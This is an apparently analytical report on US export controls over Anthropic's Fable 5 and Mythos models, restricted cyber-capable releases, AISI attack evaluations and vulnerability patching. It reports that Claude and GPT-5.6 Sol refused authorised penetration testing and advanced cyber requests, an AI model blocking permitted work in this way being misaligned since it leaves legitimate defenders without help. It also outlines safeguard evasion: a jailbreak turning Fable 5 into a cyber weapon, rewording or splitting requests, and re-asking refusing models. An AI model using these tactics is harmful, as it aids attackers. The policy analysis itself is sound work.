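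Commerce withdrew its remaining restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and promised to restore it to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Alongside the lifting of controls, and possibly in exchange for it, Anthropic trained a new classifier and agreed to give officials earlier access to future models and to report serious jailbreaks promptly. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

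The government kept some influence over access to Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials to restore access for its other American and foreign partners.

### Is using a model an export?

Under American export rules, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign person on US soil makes a "deemed export". The law treats the company as if it had sent the technology to the country the person comes from. The Commerce Department can also send a company a private notice, called an "is informed" letter, that immediately imposes a licence requirement. It has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

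According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, from the department's regulations, covers the risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That risk is a natural basis for banning Chinese customers, but it is hard to see how it justifies a ban on Canadian civilians.

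To defend the order in court, Commerce would have had to show that the models were controlled technology and that using them released that technology. It had a reasonable argument on the first point, at least for the weights, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the clearest fit for export control. But a customer never receives the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign engineers, including people it might need to fix the safeguards.

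On the second point, Commerce's own past statements weakened its case. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Harvard Law Review essay also cites a 2016 rule under which theoretical or potential access to technology doesn't count as a release.

Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the compiled version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, though it is laborious, yet the regulations exclude compiled code from the deemed export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing a compiled program a controlled release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

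Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build things such as cyberattack tools. This theory avoids the question of whether technology was released, since the user plainly receives the answers. It would support limits on dangerous answers. To also ban foreigners from asking Fable 5 for something harmless, such as a recipe, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

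Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before the letter became public. The Harvard essay, which examines the letter's wording, calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's judgement seems better, particularly because the letter applied to the models as a whole and did not specify any dangerous category of answer.

No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to overturn it. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. A future administration could therefore send a similar letter, and the developer would again have to choose between obeying it and challenging it at its own legal risk.

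### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick said he feared that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An administration official told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its national security systems.

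The last of these arguments is the most persuasive in principle, because a short delay can help defenders who use it. Officials haven't said what they strengthened during the 18 days of controls, so there is no way to judge whether this delay helped. The delay also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had chosen.

Semafor reported a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Removing that company would have addressed this concern directly. But the jailbreak would have worked for anyone, including American criminals, so banning foreigners was a poor remedy for it. The order stopped American criminals only because Anthropic couldn't apply it as written.

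Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the order had a factual basis. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

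Anthropic later reported that, in its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model that Anthropic tested could do this, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

On the public record, Stamos has the stronger case. Amazon's findings are the only evidence that anyone has described in detail, and Amazon or a rival developer could easily contradict the tests that Anthropic reports if they were wrong. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the jailbreak, and Stamos works for an AI security company. He also saw an analysis of the research, which may have left things out, and the government may have classified evidence that neither he nor Anthropic has seen.

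If he's right, the order prevented very little harm from this jailbreak, because an attacker could have switched to another model the same evening. It might still have prevented harm from another, unreported jailbreak. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, and the company said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. With so little use beforehand, the absence of known attacks during the shutdown can't show that it worked.

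Politics makes the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. However, OpenAI faced much milder limits within two weeks on a model it described as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking skill.

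### Who should choose the customers

TechCentral reported that Altman accepted safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI argued in its announcement that government approval shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI also chooses customers for its own cyber models, which weakens its argument as an objection to selecting customers at all. Its complaint is about who chooses, and it loses revenue while officials decide.

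The government has an advantage over any single developer, because a customer the government turns away can't try another American supplier. Officials may also know about threats that companies don't.

In June 2026 the government took part in access decisions, as Shevlane had suggested regulators might, but it published no criteria for either list. A company left off couldn't tell whether it had failed a security test, lacked a contact in Washington or applied too late. Trump's executive order had told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get advanced cyber tools, but it is impossible to check whether any of these institutions benefited from a list of about 20 undisclosed customers.

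Anthropic said government officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but that the June order didn't meet this standard. Rozenshtein likewise thinks Congress needs to create a framework with meaningful standards if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off.

### Rules on renting computing power

The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the export question by letting the Commerce Department control remote access to items covered by its export rules. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown. The firm sees the bill as a sign that the department doesn't yet have this power, although Lutnick assumed in his letter that it did.

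The bill would most obviously affect access to chips. A Chinese company that can't import an advanced Nvidia chip may rent one in a data centre abroad and control it over the internet. Unlike a customer of a hosted model, a company that rents enough chips can train a new model or run an open-weight one, and no developer can refuse its requests.

Commerce has since restricted some of these rentals by regulation. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers certain overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing power to customers headquartered in China or another restricted jurisdiction. In guidance on 1 December, Commerce said that some operators already providing such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. It will consider each request individually,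 so existing customers won't necessarily lose access.

This rule should be easier to apply than the June order because few companies rent computing power on that scale, and an operator can check each one's headquarters and ownership before signing a large contract. As Lin describes it, the rule covers the supply of computing power, so it wouldn't by itself stop the lawful sale of hosted American models to Chinese companies' Singapore subsidiaries.

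The two kinds of restriction may also affect Chinese developers at different times. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects action against distillation to slow updates to existing models first, because developers use other models' answers in the later stages of training. Limits on rented chips would have a greater effect on the long initial training of a new flagship model. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

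It's too early to see such an effect. The Chinese developer Zhipu was already behind schedule with its next model, GLM-5.5, a week after the rule came into force, but a delay so soon probably had other causes as well. One source thought the restrictions could push the release into 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says the effect will vary, since Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than developers that also train on Chinese chips do.

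China issued draft export rules of its own in October 2026. Chan expects the performance gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, but he thinks a move to domestic chips could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

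## Have restricted releases bought time or prevented harm?

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair software before attackers had a comparable model. If Anthropic had instead sold the model to everyone on 7 April 2026, Mozilla could still have used it to find flaws in its Firefox browser, but attackers could have searched the same code at the same time. The restriction therefore prevented harm only if, during the restricted period, defenders fixed flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and used first, and nobody can directly observe how many such flaws there were.

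### Studies that could measure the effect

Anthropic could have randomly given half of the organisations that qualified for Mythos Preview early access, then compared how many flaws each half fixed. This would measure how much early access helps defenders, but not how much the restrictions hinder attackers, because both halves would face the same attackers.

Counting break-ins instead of fixes would come closer to measuring harm, but serious break-ins are rare. If early access cut the share of organisations suffering one during the trial from 2% to 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas Project Glasswing had about 200 in total.

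Comparing the roughly 50 partners who joined Glasswing in April with the 150 who joined in June could be misleading, because the April group included some of the world's largest technology companies, which would probably have fixed more flaws anyway. The later partners also benefited from fixes to software that the earlier ones supplied.

A cheaper study would run the best models publicly available in April 2026 on the code in which Mythos Preview found flaws. If those models also found a flaw, attackers could have found it without access to Mythos Preview.

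Nobody appears to have published a study of any of these kinds for Mythos Preview. The available evidence consists of capability tests, counts of flaws and a few reports of misuse.

### Three estimates of the lead time

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fable 5, Anthropic's public model of the same class, followed after 63 days. An attacker who wants to avoid a provider's safeguards altogether needs an open-weight model, which usually takes longer to appear.

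The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated this delay in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

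| Event | Days after 7 April | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | OpenAI's customers, with safeguards |
| Fable 5 | 63 | Anthropic's customers, with safeguards |
| A comparable open-weight model, if the gap of four to seven months holds | 122 to 214 (7 August to 7 November) | Anyone, without effective safeguards |

The last row is the least certain. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest jumps it had seen. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later jointly tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks.

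Restricting access to Mythos Preview may also have lengthened the delay before a comparable open-weight model arrives. AISI measured the gap from the release of models that the public could pay to use, so rival developers could study those models and train on their answers from the start. Few outsiders could do that with Mythos Preview. If the four to seven months are counted from the release of Fable 5 instead, a comparable open-weight model would arrive between 9 October 2026 and 9 January 2027, and the restriction would have delayed it by up to 63 days. This assumes that developers of open-weight models learn a good deal from closed ones.

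Anthropic expected its lead over other companies to last longer than 16 days. On 2 June, almost six weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, it predicted that many of them would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. This doesn't contradict the 16-day estimate, because the prediction was about many companies and GPT-5.5 came from only one. But Anthropic had written on 22 May that models with similar cyber skills would "soon be more broadly available", which suggests that it didn't think GPT-5.5 had similar skills.

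### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI's tests are the best public comparison of the two models. AISI builds small simulated company networks with known weaknesses, gives a model a foothold inside, and tests whether it can take over the whole network. Attacking one network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. A second network, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems.

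The results for the first version of Mythos Preview come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The others, including those for a newer version that Anthropic supplied later, come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

| Model | Network | Attempts | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 10 | 3 |
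| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 10 | 6 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 10 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 did as well as the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3, but so few attempts are weak evidence that the newer version was better. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because no model had completed it before.

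The models perform almost equally well on AISI's shorter tasks. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the sixth too once AISI removed its token limit.

Mythos Preview may have had a longer lead at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic says the model did best on two academic tests of this, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but it supported the development of both, so another test would be useful. On the public evidence, a rival had roughly caught up on simulated network attacks after 16 days, but it's unclear when, or whether, one caught up at writing exploits.

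The networks were also easier targets than most real companies. They had no staff watching for intruders, and models weren't penalised for setting off alerts. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. A lead in these tests may therefore matter most to small organisations with weak security, most of which weren't Glasswing partners.

AISI doesn't say in either post whether the models' safeguards were on. AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. A criminal with an ordinary GPT-5.5 account might have got much less help than a government tester did.

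### Equal capability and equal usefulness

A public model that refuses to help attackers isn't a full substitute for one that agrees. If the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 work, restricting access to Mythos Preview delayed attackers by more than 16 or 63 days, because neither public model gave them the help that the restriction withheld. Some evidence supports this. Claude may block even authorised penetration testing for unverified users, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, and OpenAI's later general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed almost no advanced cyber requests in the company's own tests.

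How much this helps depends on the attacker. A novice who gives up after a refusal has to wait for a comparable open-weight model. A skilled team can reword its requests, divide the work into harmless-looking parts or look for a jailbreak. If such a team needed a week to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards, it would have been only 23 days behind the Glasswing partners. Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 within three days of its release, although weaker models could apparently produce what they got from it.

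Anthropic's judgement also weakens the argument. On 22 May, when GPT-5.5 had been out for a month, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. If GPT-5.5 was as capable as AISI's results suggest, then by Anthropic's standard its safeguards weren't strong enough to extend the lead by much.

Open-weight models do almost nothing to stop attackers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks but complied when the testers asked again. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder. The models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But V4-Pro got less far into The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which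 wasn't a frontier model when it came out seven months earlier. Extra attempts won't make up for this if V4-Pro gets stuck at the same step each time.

### How the lead compares with a 90-day deadline

By convention, people who find software flaws usually give the supplier 90 days from discovery before they publish the details. If the supplier releases a patch sooner, the finder waits about another 45 days so that users can install it.

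Suppose a security team starts work the day after Mythos Preview's launch and reports one flaw a day to software suppliers. The table shows how many flaws the suppliers would have patched by the time each rival arrived if each patch took 14 or 90 days.

| Comparable model arrives | Flaws reported | Patched, at 14 days each | Patched, at 90 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 16 (GPT-5.5) | 16 | 2 | 0 |
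| Day 63 (Fable 5) | 63 | 49 | 0 |
| Day 122 (open-weight, early estimate) | 122 | 108 | 32 |
| Day 214 (open-weight, late estimate) | 214 | 200 | 124 |

Suppliers who take the full 90 days to patch each flaw have patched none by the time Fable 5 comes out, while those who take 14 days have patched more than three-quarters. In this case, how fast suppliers work matters at least as much as how long the access restriction lasts.

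Restricting access for longer also doesn't reduce the number of flaws waiting for a patch. If repairs take 90 days, 90 flaws are waiting on both day 122 and day 214, because new reports arrive as fast as patches. The backlog shrinks only when suppliers patch faster or the flaws begin to run out.

A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. If a supplier learned of a flaw on 7 April and took two weeks to fix it, the patch would have come out on 21 April. If users then took 45 days to install it, they would have finished on 5 June, four days before Fable 5 was released. Even with a prompt supplier, then, patching would have taken nearly the whole restricted period and would not have finished before GPT-5.5 was released.

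The 14-day figure in the example comes from Anthropic, which said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because Anthropic's figure could include only flaws that maintainers had already patched. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, so the slower repairs were not yet counted.

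Anthropic now thinks 90 days is too long to wait before disclosing a software flaw. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, from January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, because when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If so, restricting access to a model can't keep its discoveries private for months. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet protocols themselves. Power companies and hospitals, which Anthropic most wants to protect, are therefore among those likely to need more time than any recent lead has given them.

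### Flaws found, confirmed and patched

The published totals for Glasswing mix several kinds of count. A flaw that a model reports may not be real, and even a confirmed flaw remains dangerous until someone patches it.

At the launch, Anthropic (2026) said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had begun finding flaws before any partner joined, and it could have reported these without giving anyone else access to the model. Partners then found many more, and by 22 May they and Anthropic had together found over 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the two most serious levels.

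Anthropic published a much larger figure in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that over 9,300 patches had been released, about 7% of the number of flaws. The share of flaws fixed may be higher, since one patch can repair several.

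Only 33 organisations supplied data for these figures, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times greater. Scaling up to all of the roughly 200 partners would multiply the figures by six, so the estimate isn't unreasonable. But the partners who had found the most may have been the most likely to reply, in which case scaling up this way would overstate the impact.

Outsiders can't check most of the repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that they can measure only repairs to open-source software, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without telling anyone. Cloudflare reported finding 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but Anthropic's account doesn't include how many Cloudflare fixed. Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 flaws in Firefox 150, the clearest example of completed repairs.

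Anthropic runs a public dashboard that tracks the flaws it reports in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the number of flaws that Anthropic had reported and the number that maintainers had patched by 22 May. The later figures come from the 2 November update of the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
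|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic puts the most serious ones first in the queue. The confirmed flaws include some that someone else had already reported and some that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix.

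Maintainers had been told about only 1,862 of the flaws the firms had confirmed. More than 4,000 others had not been reported. Duplicates may explain some of these, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report them all, so part of the delay occurs before maintainers learn of a flaw. Maintainers also received another 3,225 reports that had no outside review and may include false alarms.

Volunteers may not be able to handle reports any faster. By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends a model's findings straight to the project. By November the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from the service. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming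 Findings* (2026). The 24% that they accepted is far below the 94% for findings that security firms had chosen and checked, though one project can't show how well the scanner works in general.

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, concludes that Anthropic's Glasswing project looks like "a staggering failure", having counted only 217 fixes among its 37,966 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats that count. The 217 comes from a public ledger that Anthropic updates in batches, and Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patches on the same date. Comparing either number with all 37,966 findings is also unfair to maintainers, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

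VulnCheck is right that progress has been slow, though. Even by Anthropic's figures, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them almost seven months after the launch. By then, GPT-5.5 had been available for more than six months. For open-source software, the restricted release gave defenders many flaws to fix but not nearly enough time to do it.

### Could public models have found the same flaws?

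If public models could have found most of these flaws in April, then restricting Mythos Preview kept little from attackers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls it "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, but he gives no test results. He also objects that Anthropic withholds the details others would need to judge its claims.

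Mozilla's experience is evidence against him. It found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla searched different versions and may have worked harder or used better tools the second time, so the comparison isn't controlled. But it is hard to explain a tenfold difference by these factors alone.

Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Customers of its scanning tool, Claude Security, used the public Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws within three weeks of the tool's launch. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic had recorded by November. Companies fix their own code faster than open-source volunteers do, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better. But the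 customers' patches show that defenders could do useful work without access to the restricted model.

Duplicate findings might also show how often different people find the same flaw. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and about 1,670 in November. It attributes the increase to other people finding flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. The increase could also come from a late update to the ledger, or from Claude finding the same flaw more than once.

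A fair test would give each model the whole codebase as it was before the patch. Pointing a model to the faulty function makes the task much easier, since finding it is a large part of the work. The test would also need to count false alarms, give each model the same budget, and use models trained before the flaw became public, because later ones may have seen the answer in training. Outside researchers could now test public models this way on the flaws whose details Anthropic has published. They would still need Anthropic to disclose how long Mythos Preview searched and how many false alarms it raised.

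### Recorded misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign whose operators had used a publicly available model. The restricted model Mythos Preview wasn't announced until five months later, so the attackers had no access restrictions to get past. The case suggests that restricting the most capable model prevents only attacks that weaker public models aren't good enough for.

Much less is known about misuse of gated models. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview from its launch day said they avoided security tasks, and the suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos rests on one unnamed source. No developer appears to have reported a customer or intruder using a gated model in an attack.

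The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no such attack happened. A victim can see the malicious traffic but not which model helped produce it. The developer may never see the prompts, or may delete them before anyone knows to look. A spy agency may also hold a software flaw for years before using it. If attackers had used a gated model five times, and each case had an independent 10% chance of becoming public with the model named, there would still be a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none had.

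Records of attacks on particular flaws are a little more informative. VulnCheck has tracked 442 flaws that the public CVE catalogue credits Anthropic with discovering, and it knows of attacks on only two. One was a critical flaw in the publishing program Ghost that let anyone read its database without logging in. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

It could equally be a sign of success, since attackers get less use from a flaw that defenders have already patched. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to compare similar flaws that defenders patched early and late. It would also help to know whether attackers found the two exploited flaws independently or read about them in a public advisory.

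### The effect on Chinese developers

Access restrictions may also slow rival developers by denying them the restricted models' answers as training data. The reported delays at Zhipu and Moonshot can't be clearly attributed to this effect. Zhipu fell behind in the same month that the US rule on rented computing power took effect, and Moonshot's delay is only a forecast of what would happen if it lost access to rented computing power.

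Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the blocks on distillation and the computing restrictions together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* adds that companies that only build applications on AI models had felt very little effect.

It's also unclear how much the developers depended on distillation. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. According to Lin, Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design, though a company in its position would probably deny distillation whether or not it had happened.

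Comparing developers might help to separate the causes. If lost computing power were the main problem, Moonshot and Alibaba, which depend more on overseas data centres, should slow down before Zhipu and DeepSeek, which have worked with Huawei to use its chips. Zhipu's delay doesn't fit that pattern very well, but moving to new chips can also cause delays, and one late model isn't enough to identify the cause.

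AISI's measurements show no slowdown before then. Anthropic banned Chinese-owned customers in September 2025, yet the gap between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks narrowed over the following months. The ban may have had so little effect because many Chinese users still reached Claude through resellers and foreign subsidiaries. Chinese developers may also have improved for reasons unrelated to Claude.

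Kimi K3's weak results on exploits are a more promising sign for the restrictions. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why its exploit skills lag behind its general ability. A developer may be able to collect millions of Claude's answers about ordinary programming but very few about advanced attacks, because the public models refuse to give them and the developer can't access the restricted ones. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is correct, safeguards and access restrictions delay the spread of hacking skills even while general ability spreads quickly.

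### Customers who switch to other models

Some of the people a restriction excludes will use something else. Goldman Sachs cut off its Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic's models in April 2026, and JPMorgan Chase did the same in June, based on a strict reading of Anthropic's terms. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, expected most foreigners who couldn't use the best American models to choose much cheaper Chinese ones that were "good enough". He wrote this during the US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ended within a week.

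His column is an opinion piece and gives no count of customers who had switched, but AISI's prices make the prediction plausible. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The clearest sign of actual switching is from Russia, where Chinese models' share of requests more than doubled on one platform as Anthropic tightened its checks.

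Country rules probably cause much more switching than gated releases do. When Anthropic cuts off a Hong Kong bank, the bank has to replace a tool that its programmers use every day. A company that Anthropic never admitted to Mythos has nothing to replace and can go on using Fable. Price also attracts customers to Chinese models even when no restriction applies, so the access rules cause only some of the departures.

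Switching affects safety as well as sales, because no provider can monitor a customer who runs an open-weight model on its own computers. This hardly matters for a bank that wants help with ordinary programming, but it matters more when Anthropic or OpenAI turns away a legitimate penetration tester, who may then get used to working with a model such as Kimi K3. If that tester later attacks someone, no AI company will have a record of the prompts used.
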